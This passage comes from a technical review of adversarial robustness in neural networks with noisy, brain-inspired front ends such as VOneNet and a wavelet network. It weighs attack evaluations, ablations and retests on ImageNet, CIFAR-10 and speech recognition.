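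Dapello and colleagues attacked each network on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, using PGD with 64 steps of size ε/32. For the noisy networks, they averaged ten gradients at each step, or 640 gradients per image. They used two budgets in each of three norms: L∞, L2 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

The attack budgets were small. The larger L∞ budget was 1/255, one step on the brightness scale and an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The smaller was 1/1020, a quarter of a step and too small for a monitor to display. These values were chosen because ordinary networks are so fragile that the larger budgets already bring them close to chance accuracy.

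The table gives clean accuracy and the average robust accuracy over the six attacks. The row for VOneResNet50 without noise combines the accuracy of the full network with the differences that Dapello and colleagues reported after removing the noise and retraining.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% |
| VOneResNet50 trained and tested without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% |
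| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 62.4% | 52.3% |

VOneResNet50 almost matched the adversarially trained network under attack and was 9.3 points more accurate on clean images. Adding the VOneBlock to AlexNet and CORnet-S also made them substantially more robust.

The near tie with adversarial training depends on the small budgets, though. The attacks lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10.1 points from its clean level and VOneResNet50's by 20.6. The adversarially trained network had trained against changes of up to 4/255, four times the largest L∞ change in the test. VOneResNet50 matched ResNet50's accuracy under perturbations about four times as large, but it was still near chance at 4/255. These experiments leave open whether the noise helps at the larger budgets used to test most other defenses. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) later examined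 this question on CIFAR-10.

Averaging gradients over the noise changed most of the results only modestly. The next table compares attacks that used one and ten gradient samples per step, and also includes results for the network trained and tested without noise.

| Attack budget | One sample | Ten samples | No noise in training or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 1/1020 | 63.4% | 61.9% | 29.7% |
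| L∞, 1/255 | 36.4% | 30.3% | 1.1% |
| L2, 0.15 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 43.7% |
| L2, 0.6 | 45.3% | 44.3% | 4.2% |
| L1, 40 | 64.4% | 64.2% | 40.5% |
| L1, 160 | 42.2% | 40.4% | 3.9% |

Averaging lowered robust accuracy by 6.1 points at an L∞ budget of 1/255 and by at most 1.8 points elsewhere. The larger drop may occur because the L∞ step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves a pixel whose gradient is mostly noise as far as one whose gradient is clear. An L2 step moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Noise would then waste more of the attacker's budget under the L∞ norm.

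### The reviewers' objections and stronger attacks

In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of the VOneNet paper, the first reviewer was "very skeptical" because researchers had broken almost all earlier defenses of this kind, and wrote that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The reviewer also worried that averaging had only a small effect, since it usually strengthens an attack on a noisy network considerably. With a mean response of about 0.3 and Poisson-like noise, ten samples might be too few to show the effect. The reviewer further objected that steps of ε/32 could trap the attack in a local optimum, that the paper mentioned no random restarts and that it used only PGD. Another reviewer could not tell how accurate the gradient estimates were, or how much the attack depended on their accuracy.

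The objection to small steps applies especially to a noisy network. In the earlier example, which used the same 64 steps of ε/32, single-draw gradients moved a pixel by only 0.32ε on average. Larger steps would move the pixel further, and drawing more samples per step would waste fewer steps.

Dapello and colleagues responded with a grid search on 500 images at the L∞ budget of 1/255. They varied the step size from ε/32 to ε/2 and the number of gradient samples from 1 to 128. Steps of ε/8 worked best, and at that size more than 16 samples gave no further improvement. With 128 samples, robust accuracy fell from 29.15% under the original settings to 26.0%, compared with 0.8% for plain ResNet50. They then ran 1,000 steps with 16 samples each (16,000 gradients per image), which lowered accuracy by only another 0.5 points. Adding 5 to 10 random restarts did not strengthen the attack.

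This is a good answer to the objections about sample size, step size and restarts. Going from 10 to 128 samples reduces the sampling error by a factor of about 3.6. If that error had been the main protection, robust accuracy should have fallen by much more than three points. But some of the original score came from bad gradient estimates. Going from one sample to ten lowered robust accuracy by 6.1 points, and the best settings in the grid search lowered it by another 3.2. Together these reductions are about a quarter of VOneResNet50's original lead over ResNet50 at this budget. The fraction is approximate because the two reductions come from different sets of images.

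The researchers also showed that robust accuracy fell steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grew, and that multi-step attacks were more effective than single-step ones. These checks rule out useless gradients, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* showed that a noisy defense can pass both and still owe its advantage to a weak attack. The grid search is much better evidence because it directly tested whether a more accurate gradient would strengthen the attack.

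Dapello and colleagues partly answered the objection to using only PGD. They argued that attacks that follow the decision boundary are poorly suited to a noisy network, because its boundary moves with each draw of the noise. They therefore turned off the noise before trying one such attack, by Brendel and Bethge. The attack started from images that already fooled the network, which PGD had found with the much larger budget of 8/255, and searched along the boundary for smaller changes. At budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, its results were nearly identical to PGD's. Misleading gradients close to the original image would probably not have stopped an attack that started far away, so this is useful evidence that the noise-free network's robustness is real.

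The noisy network itself was attacked only with PGD. Every setting in the grid search maximized the cross-entropy loss averaged over noise draws, and none of the controls used a different loss or averaged the class scores before computing the loss. Both changes have made attacks on other randomized classifiers much stronger. The controls also didn't include testing the noisy network on adversarial images crafted on the noise-free version, an easy way to check whether a surrogate gradient works better. Using more noise draws cannot fix an attack that optimizes the wrong quantity, so true robust accuracy at 1/255 may be well below 26%.

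After the reply, the first reviewer was still "somewhat skeptical" and saw no clear explanation of why the VOneBlock should help, but supported acceptance because the researchers promised to release their code. NeurIPS accepted the paper but noted in its meta-review the reviewers' concerns about how the paper assessed robustness.

### How much comes from training with noise

Dapello and colleagues also responded to the worry about gradients by telling the reviewers that most of VOneNet's robustness came from training the later layers on noisy V1 responses, not from noise during the attack. Their paper contains most of the comparisons needed to test this claim.

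Each ablation removed or changed one component of the VOneBlock and retrained the network from scratch. Removing the noise lowered average robust accuracy by 30.6 points. The other five changes lowered it by at most 4.5 points, with the largest drop coming from replacing all complex cells with simple ones. At the L∞ budget of 1/255, training and testing without noise lowered accuracy by 29.2 points to about 1.1%, hardly better than plain ResNet50. Biologically realistic filters therefore provide almost no protection by themselves at this budget.

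But this comparison removes training noise and test-time noise together. To separate them, Dapello and colleagues took the network trained with noise and switched the noise off only for the attack and the final classification. The network kept "over half" of the gain in robustness over ResNet50. In their reply to the reviewers, they gave the figure as 70%.

If these shares refer to the average over the six attacks, the full gain of 34.7 points divides as follows. The V1 filters and cells without noise contribute 4.1 points. If the network keeps half of the gain with the noise off, training noise contributes another 13 points and test-time noise 17. If it keeps 70%, training noise contributes 20 points and test-time noise 10. The gain that remains without test-time noise includes the filters' contribution, so training noise accounts for most of the full gain only in the second case.

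Either way, training with noise makes the later layers considerably more robust. Both networks in this comparison are deterministic and have the same filters, so the noise cannot have hidden any gradients, and the Brendel-Bethge attack supports the result. This is the paper's strongest evidence that noise can give real robustness. The contribution of test-time noise is less certain. The grid search suggests that more accurate estimates of the same gradient would not eliminate this contribution, so the noise may blur small perturbations, but an attack with a better loss might still remove part of the benefit.

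### Why training noise might help

A short calculation suggests how noise could lead to sturdier weights. Let $a_i$ be the mean response of unit i in the VOneBlock, on the scale of spike counts, and let L(a) be the loss as a function of all these responses. Since the noise is independent across units and has variance $a_i$, the expected loss during training is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L(a) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i^2}.$$

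Suppose there are only two classes, and the later layers compute a score s, the correct class's score minus the other's, that is roughly linear near a. If the network gives the correct class a probability of p, the extra term becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i a_i\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i}\right)^2.$$

Noise thus acts as a penalty on sensitivity to the active units. Adversarial changes to the image affect the score through these same sensitivities, so reducing them limits how much an attacker can change the score. Because the penalty squares each sensitivity, it is smallest for a given total when the network spreads its reliance over many units. The approximation assumes weak noise, and the VOneBlock's noise is strong, so the formula gives a reason for the effect but cannot predict its size. In 2021, Dapello and colleagues still wrote that it was unclear how VOneNets achieve their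 robustness, and they looked for an explanation in the geometry of the activations.

Training with noise on the input image did not have the same effect. Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50 with a ResNet50 trained on specially chosen pixel noise and on images with altered textures. The noise-trained model handled ordinary image corruptions much better than plain ResNet50, but its accuracy over the six adversarial attacks averaged only 17.3%, against 16.4% for plain ResNet50. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier finding that random pixel noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

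The location of the noise in the network also seems to matter. The researchers added the same kind of noise, with the same scaling to spike counts, to the first block of a plain ResNet50. They compared the networks on the average of accuracy under attack and accuracy on corrupted images. The noise improved ResNet50 by less than half of VOneResNet50's total improvement, and by less than half of the roughly 14.5 points that noise added to a network with V1 filters. The scaling addresses a reviewer's suspicion that the noise was relatively weak in ResNet50 simply because its activations were larger.

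One reviewer criticized the combined measure because noise and filters might help with different problems, and the separate results largely support this. Removing the noise lowered robust accuracy by 30.6 points but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.5 points. Removing simple cells lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 4.8 points and robust accuracy by only 2.0. The comparison with ResNet50 therefore shows that noise and V1 filters work better together, but gives no separate figure for adversarial attacks.

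Two other experiments varied the effective strength of the noise. In the first, the researchers tested VOneBlocks with 64 to 1,024 channels. More channels improved clean accuracy, but the networks with 64 and 128 channels were the most robust, so the researchers concluded that having more channels could not explain VOneNet's robustness. The result also fits the idea that more independent units let the next layer average away more of the noise, which would improve clean accuracy but weaken the defense.

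In the second experiment, they lengthened the time window for counting spikes from 25 to 200 milliseconds. This roughly halves the noise relative to the mean response, but robustness changed little and tended to be slightly higher with shorter windows. Since they retrained the network for each window, its later layers could adapt to the new noise level. A defense that relied mainly on hiding the gradient would probably have lost more robustness when its noise weakened this much, although this evidence is indirect.

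### The cost on clean and low-contrast images

VOneResNet50 classifies 71.7% of clean images correctly, 3.9 percentage points fewer than ResNet50. Removing the noise recovers 2.6 points, so the noise accounts for about two-thirds of the loss and the fixed front end for the rest. One reviewer called the drop substantial, while Dapello and colleagues described clean performance as largely intact. The drop is much smaller than the 13.2-point drop from adversarial training in their comparison, although that training was meant for larger perturbations.

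The loss of accuracy is larger than average on images with little contrast. ResNet50 correctly classified 43.6% of images with artificial fog, and VOneResNet50 only 30.1%. Removing the noise raised VOneResNet50's accuracy by 12.0 points, almost to the level of ResNet50. On images with artificially reduced contrast, ResNet50 classified 38.8% correctly and VOneResNet50 28.5%, and removing the noise restored 10.0 points. Poisson-like noise probably causes this loss directly. A unit with mean response μ has a signal-to-noise ratio (mean divided by standard deviation) of √μ, so when low contrast reduces the response to a quarter, the ratio falls by half.

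### A successor with two sources of noise

V1 receives its input from the retina through a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) puts a model of these earlier stages before the VOneBlock. This model adjusts for overall brightness, applies filters that respond to differences between a spot and its surroundings, normalizes local contrast and then adds noise. The combined network is called EVNet.

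An attacker now has to differentiate through two layers of noise. Neurons in the retina and LGN are less variable than a Poisson process, so the variance of the first layer's noise is below the mean response. The V1 filters pass this noise on, and the VOneBlock adds enough of its own for the total variance to equal the mean response. Neighboring V1 filters share many subcortical inputs, so some of the early noise is correlated across them and does not cancel as easily as independent noise.

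In an earlier version of the paper, Piper and colleagues averaged 32 gradients at each of 16 PGD steps. They said the extra noise required more than the 10 used for VOneNet. On 500 images at a budget of 1/255, they found that averaging more than 32 had a limited effect. The later version used VOneNet's settings of 10 gradients at each of 64 steps. The two attacks need similar amounts of computation, 512 and 640 gradients per image. Both versions use PGD with the cross-entropy loss, so the doubts about the choice of loss also apply to EVNet.

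The earlier version also provides a second measurement of VOneNet's robustness. Piper and colleagues trained a slightly modified VOneResNet50, with finer filters and a 50-millisecond spike window, and attacked it with 32 samples per step. It kept 29.5% accuracy at 1/255, very close to the original 30.3%, but only 1.1% at 4/255 and none at 16/255. ResNet50 kept 0.6% at 1/255 and 0.2% at both larger budgets. The gain at 1/255 is therefore repeatable under this type of attack, but it almost completely disappears at 4/255.

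An average over attacks also depends heavily on the chosen budgets. The modified VOneResNet50 averaged 26.6% over twelve attacks, compared with 51.1% for the original network over six, mainly because the twelve included larger budgets. EVNet had a lower average than VOneResNet50 in this version but did better against the larger L1 and L2 perturbations.

The subcortical front end also made other networks more robust, with a larger drop in clean accuracy. Under the later version's attack, it raised the robust accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a compact classifier, from 2.0% to 31.1% at 1/255, while clean accuracy fell from 68.1% to 61.4%. For CORnet-Z, a small network loosely modeled on the visual system, robust accuracy rose from 0.7% to 19.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 53.2% to 44.7%. These changes combine the effects of the filters, the normalization and the noise.

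Piper and colleagues' ablations do not isolate the contribution of the noise. When they removed the subcortical noise, they amplified the noise in the VOneBlock to keep the total noise Poisson-like, so this variant tested only where the noise is added. Attacking EVNet with all its noise switched off would show how much of its robustness comes from the weights.

Another of their experiments suggests that such a test would slightly understate the benefit of training with noise. They ran the network several times on the same image and averaged the activations shortly after the VOneBlock, which removes much of the noise before it reaches the later layers. This lowered accuracy on clean images, whereas averaging the final outputs raised it slightly. Layers trained on noisy input apparently work a little worse without it. If the same is true of VOneNet, this mismatch caused part of its loss of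 robustness with the noise off, and its weights contribute somewhat more than the noise-off test indicates.

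## VOneNet noise retested on CIFAR-10 at the usual attack strength

Dapello and colleagues tested VOneNets on ImageNet with much smaller perturbations than most defenses face. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe put the same noisy front end on a CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked it at 8/255, the usual budget for that dataset. Its accuracy under PGD fell slightly below chance. They also built a noisy network from wavelets that did better, but its measured robustness differed greatly between PGD and AutoAttack.

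### A small classifier at 8/255

Su and Kempe started with a network of three convolutional layers and replaced the first layer with the VOneBlock, including its Poisson-like noise. As a baseline, they trained the original three-layer network on adversarial examples. They attacked each network with a single gradient step, with 20 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack. For the noisy networks, they averaged ten gradients at each PGD step and used AutoAttack's "rand" version. Each PGD step was a quarter of the budget, compared with 1/32 in the VOneNet paper, where a reviewer had criticized the step size.

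| Network | Clean | One step | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with Poisson-like noise | 58.66% | 18.07% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| VOneBlock trained and tested without noise | 64.42% | 1.51% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Adversarially trained baseline | 58.07% | 33.94% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

The noisy network and the adversarially trained one have almost the same clean accuracy, which makes them easy to compare. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network kept 22 points more accuracy. The two approaches had nearly tied on ImageNet with small perturbations.

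A network that ignored the image and guessed among CIFAR-10's ten classes would be right 10% of the time, even under attack. A network that uses the image can score lower, because an attack pushes each image toward a wrong answer. PGD at this budget usually reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. Su and Kempe therefore describe the VOneNet's robustness as slight but genuine.

A small nonzero score is weak evidence for a noisy network, though, because noise makes some answers random, and a tenth of random answers are right. Suppose the network answered at random on a fraction r of passes, whatever the image. Its clean accuracy could then be at most 1 − 0.9r, so a clean accuracy of 58.66% limits r to about 46%. Random answers would then supply at most 4.6 of the 9.47 points. They could supply more if the noise makes answers random more often on attacked images, which is likely if those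 images lie close to a decision boundary.

### Why AutoAttack was the weaker attack

AutoAttack, which includes a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, is usually at least as strong as ordinary PGD. It was stronger on all four networks without noise, including the adversarially trained baseline, but weaker on all 14 noisy networks that Su and Kempe tested. The noisy VOneNet kept 27.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost three times its accuracy under PGD and more than it kept after a single gradient step. Judged by AutoAttack alone, it would seem slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network. Accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so the lower PGD figure is the better estimate.

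The choice of attack matters even more for the wavelet network. This network replaces the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, which applies fixed wave-shaped filters to the image at several scales and combines their responses into features that change little when the image shifts. Su and Kempe then added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every unit.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
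|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 56.27% | 20.74% | 39.75% |
| 0.15 | 50.83% | 24.03% | 41.43% |
| 0.20 | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| 0.35 | 36.02% | 22.98% | 33.52% |

The best wavelet network kept 41.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.18% for the adversarially trained baseline. Under PGD, however, it kept only 24.03% to the baseline's 31.49%, and its clean accuracy was 7 points lower than the baseline's. No noise level beat the baseline on clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD. Compared with the VOneNet, the wavelet network had more than twice the accuracy under PGD, and its clean accuracy was only 2.4 points lower.

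*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests the explanation Sitawarin and colleagues suggested for AutoAttack's weakness. It studies purification defenses such as DiffPure, which clean each image with a generative model. AutoAttack's software accepts an image as adversarial after a single misclassification, so it may return an image that a noisy network usually classifies correctly. A corrected version runs 20 passes on each candidate image and keeps the image with the lowest accuracy.

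With this correction, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as the 55.96% under 20-step PGD with ten draws. Robust accuracy for two other purification defenses fell from 57.81% to 46.88% and from 50.20% to 40.62%, slightly below their PGD results. On one of the defenses, the corrected AutoAttack took five times as long as PGD.

A short calculation shows that the flaw could also explain the VOneNet result, provided that Su and Kempe scored the returned images with fresh noise. Let p be the probability that the network classifies a given clean image correctly. With probability 1 − p, the network makes an error before the attack begins, and AutoAttack leaves the image unchanged. A later pass then classifies it correctly with probability p. Chance errors on clean images alone would thus raise measured accuracy by the average of

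$$p(1-p)$$

over the test images. If p were 0.587 for every image, this would add 24 points. If the network were always right on some images and always wrong on the rest, it would add nothing. The actual gap between AutoAttack and PGD is 18 points, within this range.

Su and Kempe also tested the VOneBlock with weaker Gaussian noise, equal in size in every unit. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.05% or less at every noise level, so these networks had essentially no robustness. AutoAttack still left accuracy at 7.22% with a noise standard deviation of 0.35, 5.64% at 0.20, 4.62% at 0.15, 3.96% at 0.10 and 0.00% without noise. The apparent robustness shrinks with the noise, which further supports the explanation that it came from chance errors.

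*ADBM* (2024) suggests a different cause. In its tests of purification defenses, PGD was significantly stronger than AutoAttack, even though both averaged 20 gradients per step. AutoAttack adjusts its step size based on its progress, and random changes in the loss may cause wrong adjustments. This explanation is plausible but untested, and both problems could occur together.

Other tests of purification defenses found a similar pattern. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), PGD's advantage over AutoAttack grew as the defense added noise over more steps. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), as in the wavelet experiment, adversarially trained networks did better than purification defenses under PGD with averaging but worse under AutoAttack.

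AutoAttack works against some randomized classifiers. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) tested ensembles of three networks with different architectures, choosing one at random for each prediction. AutoAttack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to between 29% and 47%, depending on how the members had been trained. This was slightly below the members' average accuracy when PGD attacked them individually. PGD without averaging left the ensembles' accuracy at about 65%, so averaging helped AutoAttack considerably.

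But on another ensemble, whose members had a front end that masked their gradients, Boytsov and colleagues measured 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The "rand" version of AutoAttack contains only gradient attacks and omits the standard version's random-search attack, so it is poorly suited to detecting misleading gradients. Boytsov and colleagues added random search in this test, but it barely helped.

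PGD with averaging can also miss adversarial examples, even with no sampling error. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved this for ensembles of linear classifiers. Suppose a defense chooses between two linear classifiers with equal probability. Their weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, each classifier has a margin of 0.9, and the attacker may change the image by an L2 distance of 1. Moving the image the full distance directly against one classifier fools it, so the defense is wrong half the time. The gradient of the average loss points midway between the directions that attack each classifier. Moving the full distance along it reduces each margin by only 0.71 and fools neither.

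Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack targets the members of a randomized ensemble one after another. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ensembles' accuracy below that of a single adversarially trained network, although they had looked much better under averaged PGD. Their proof does not directly apply to a VOneNet, whose noise varies continuously. It still shows that a perfect average gradient does not guarantee the strongest attack, and the VOneNet's 9.47% may be too high as well.

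### Separating the filters from the noise

Su and Kempe also removed or replaced parts of the VOneBlock to find out which ones mattered. As on ImageNet, the biologically realistic filters gave almost no protection without noise.

When fixed random filters replaced the V1 filters and the same kind of noise was added, accuracy under PGD was 0.07%. This does not quite show that the noise needs V1 filters, because it may have been too weak relative to the random filters' responses. It lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points with the V1 filters but by only 0.4 points with the random ones. However, equal-sized Gaussian noise lowered the random-filter network's clean accuracy by 4.1 points and still left only 0.04% accuracy under PGD, so noise can noticeably disturb a network without protecting it.

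They then kept the V1 filters and tried simpler kinds of noise. Robustness almost disappeared, and they concluded that both the scaling to spike counts and the dependence of the noise on each unit's response seemed indispensable. The simpler kinds were also much weaker, though. For a unit with activation z, VOneNet's noise has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{az+b}}{a}, \qquad a=0.35,\quad b=0.07.$$

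Here a converts activations to spike counts, and b represents spontaneous firing. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore √0.07/0.35 ≈ 0.76 for a silent unit and √0.42/0.35 ≈ 1.85 for a unit with an activation of 1. The next table compares this noise with the alternatives.

| Noise added to the V1 filters | SD at activation 0 | SD at activation 1 | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson-like, scaled to spike counts | 0.76 | 1.85 | 58.66% | 9.47% |
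| Poisson-like, unscaled | 0 | 1.00 | 63.44% | 0.71% |
| Equal in every unit | 0.35 | 0.35 | 63.01% | 0.01% |
| Equal in every unit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 63.86% | 0.05% |

The scaled noise has nearly five times the variance of the strongest equal-sized noise at an activation of 0, and 28 times at an activation of 1. Su and Kempe's comparison therefore changed both the size and the shape of the noise, and size alone might explain the result. The equal-sized noise could have been stronger, because a standard deviation of 0.35 lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points. A fairer test would have increased the standard deviation until clean accuracy fell to about 58.7%, then compared robustness.

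The wavelet experiments come closer to such a test. With unscaled Poisson-like noise, the wavelet network had 58.55% clean accuracy and 4.11% accuracy under PGD. With equal noise of 0.10 in every unit, it had 56.27% and 20.74%. Equal noise gave about five times the robust accuracy for a loss of 2.3 points of clean accuracy, so noise that follows the statistics of neurons was a poor choice, at least on this front end. One possible reason is that unscaled Poisson-like noise leaves nearly silent units almost free of noise, so an attacker can use them reliably.

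The same standard deviation can also affect different front ends very differently. Noise of 0.35 reduced clean accuracy by 40 points with the wavelet front end and by 1.4 points with the VOneBlock. The scattering transform produces 243 channels of 8 × 8 responses, or 15,552 values, while the VOneBlock in this experiment produces 524,288, so the wavelet network's later layers have far fewer values over which to average out the noise. The typical size of the responses may differ too. Evaluators should therefore compare noise by its effect on clean accuracy or relative to the size of the responses, rather than by its raw standard deviation.

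### From CIFAR-10 back to ImageNet

Su and Kempe attribute VOneNet's earlier success to attacks at a sixteenth of the standard strength. That fraction depends on the attack budget and the dataset. Boytsov and colleagues give 4/255 as the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet on the RobustBench leaderboard. Dapello and colleagues used budgets of 1/1020, a sixteenth of that, and 1/255, a quarter of it.

An attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is also not simply eight times as strong as one at 1/255 on ImageNet. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 150,528 color values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and small changes to many values can add up. If the attacker changes all n values by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√n, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 1.52 for ImageNet at 1/255 when color values are scaled from 0 to 1. The two attacks are almost equally large by this measure. The number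 of classes and the size of the networks differ too, so the CIFAR-10 result cannot refute the ImageNet result at 1/255. Attacks with larger budgets on ImageNet networks are more informative.

In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) ran such attacks on a VOneNet with AutoAttack's step-adjusting version of PGD. They used budgets from 0.25/255 to 8/255 and tested three other brain-inspired networks on CIFAR-10. At small budgets, the brain-inspired networks were comparable to adversarially trained versions of the same architectures, and sometimes better, but they did worse at 4/255 and 8/255. This agrees with the original VOneNet results and the CIFAR-10 retest.

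Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an 18-layer network with the VOneBlock, then removed its randomness by drawing the noise once and using the same values for every test image. The attacker could therefore compute exact gradients of the network that would classify the images. Shah and Raj ran 25 steps of the same step-adjusting attack, with L∞ budgets from about 0.5/255 to 2/255 and L2 budgets up to 2.

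| Network | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, average under attack | Ecoset, clean | Ecoset, average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 71.2% | 0.8% |
| VOneBlock with frozen noise | 68.7% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 16.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 61.3% | 43.5% | 61.1% | 47.5% |

Ecoset is a collection of about 1.4 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. On both datasets, the VOneBlock gave a clear gain that random gradients or blurring from changing noise cannot explain. Dapello and colleagues found that the filters alone gave little protection, so most of the gain probably came from training with noise. Freezing the noise has an advantage over turning it off because the later layers still receive the kind of noisy input they were trained on. The VOneBlock reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but the adversarially trained network kept about three times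 as much accuracy under attack. That network had trained on perturbations as large as the largest L∞ changes in the test.

Piper and colleagues, including Tiago Marques, who helped create VOneNet, ran the newest attacks on a VOneNet with active noise. On ImageNet, their averaged PGD attack at the usual strength of 4/255 left the network with almost no robustness, as it did on CIFAR-10.

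## A noisy model of the ear, and what noise costs in clean accuracy

VOneNet's noise level came from recordings of monkey neurons, and the network was tested only on images. In a second paper, published in 2021, Dapello and colleagues asked whether noise would also protect a network that recognizes speech. They had no comparable recordings for hearing, so they tried several noise levels and kept the best one. This showed how robustness changes as the noise grows, and they looked for the reason in the geometry of the network's activations.

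### Noise after the cochlea

The network identifies which of 793 words occurs in the middle of a two-second speech clip. Its first stage imitates the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound by frequency. A bank of 211 filters splits the clip into frequency bands between 50 hertz and 10 kilohertz. The model then tracks the strength of each band over time and raises it to the power 0.3, which shrinks the difference between loud and quiet sounds. The result, called a cochleagram, is a grid of 211 frequency bands by 390 time points. An ordinary ResNet50 processes this grid as an image.

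Dapello and colleagues added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every value in the grid. Unlike VOneNet's noise, it does not grow with the response. They also trained one network without this noise and another on adversarial examples. The training clips already contained background sounds, sometimes louder than the speech. Speech networks usually learn from such mixtures, so it was unclear whether more noise inside the network would help.

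Every operation in the cochlear model has a derivative, so the attacker can change the sound wave itself. In the main comparison, the attacker could change each sample of the wave by up to ε = 0.001. Dapello and colleagues scaled each clip to a root-mean-square level of 0.1, so the largest allowed change is 40 decibels quieter than the clip. The attack took 32 PGD steps of ε/5 and averaged eight gradients at each step, for 256 gradients per clip. They acknowledged that people can often hear perturbations that fool speech networks. They wanted to learn whether noise helps in hearing as well as vision, and did not present the network as a secure speech recognizer.

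### The best noise level

Dapello and colleagues trained separate networks with σ at 0, 0.03125, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and plotted their robust accuracies as curves without giving a table. At a budget of 0.001, robust accuracy rose with the noise up to σ = 0.125 and then fell. That noise level also gave the highest accuracy averaged over all the budgets they tried.

The average response in the cochleagram is 1.1 times the noise's standard deviation at the best noise level, 4.4 times at the weakest nonzero level and 0.28 times at the strongest. The ratio for a typical VOneNet unit is about 0.57. In both networks, useful noise is about as large as the signal in a single unit. The researchers picked the best level using results on five sets of 100 test clips, so its measured advantage over neighboring levels may be slightly too large.

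### Training noise without test-time noise

At σ = 0.125 and a budget of 0.001, the network trained with noise did significantly better than the one trained without it, even when Dapello and colleagues turned the noise off for both the attack and the final classification. With the noise on, it did only slightly worse than the adversarially trained network.

The near tie with adversarial training is more informative here than VOneNet's near tie, because the adversarially trained speech network was trained on perturbations of the same size as those in the test. It also took about 114 hours to train on eight graphics processors, compared with 18 hours for the noisy network. Under L2 attacks, the adversarially trained network was again the most robust, followed by the network with noise on, the same network with noise off, and the network trained without noise.

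When the noise is off, the attacker gets the exact gradient, so random gradients cannot explain the robustness that remains. As in VOneNet, training must have changed the weights in a way that weakens the attack.

An exact gradient can still mislead an attacker, for example if the loss is nearly flat around the original sound. Dapello and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps and the step size and recorded the worst accuracy they found, and the network trained with noise kept its lead. More steps generally strengthened the attack, which would be unlikely if the gradients were useless. But all the attacks were versions of PGD, and a gradient-free attack would better test whether the gradients were misleading.

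Averaging the gradient over more than eight noise draws did not make the attack more effective, so eight were probably enough to estimate the gradient PGD followed. As with VOneNet, this does not rule out a stronger attack that uses a different loss or the exact gradient of the noise-free network.

### Noisy responses as clouds of points

A noisy network produces a cloud of activations for each sound, in a space with one dimension per unit. Dapello and colleagues measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the clouds for different sounds. Their measure, manifold capacity, is the largest number of clouds per dimension that a linear classifier can usually divide into two arbitrary groups. It is 2 if each cloud is a single point and falls as the clouds spread out. With 50 points per cloud, it cannot fall below 0.04.

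For clean sounds, capacity in the noisy speech network was 0.10 right after the noise and 0.81 in the last layer before classification. In VOneResNet50, it rose from 0.13 to 0.91 between the same two stages. The noise almost completely entangles the responses to different inputs, and later layers undo much of that entanglement.

Dapello and colleagues made a cloud for each input from 50 perturbed versions of it. Adversarial training kept these clouds compact as they passed through an image network, so nearby images ended up with similar activations. In VOneNets, which add noise at test time, the clouds grew wide, but small perturbations widened them hardly more than the noise alone did. The responses to attacked images stayed within the range that the network already produced for the clean image.

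When the researchers turned off the noise in the speech network, its clouds looked much like those of the adversarially trained network. The last layer showed the same similarity when they replaced the adversarial perturbations with random ones. Random perturbations do not depend on gradients, so misleading gradients cannot explain this result. The result supports the view that training with noise made the weights less sensitive to small perturbations, although random perturbations are much milder than the worst ones an attacker could find.

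### How overlap limits an attack

The overlap between the clouds for a clean and an attacked input limits how much harm the attack can do. Let e be the error rate of the best possible classifier at telling the two clouds apart, divided by the 50% error rate of guessing. Then, whatever the later layers compute,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{attacked}) \;\ge\; P(\text{correct}\mid\text{clean}) - (1-e).$$

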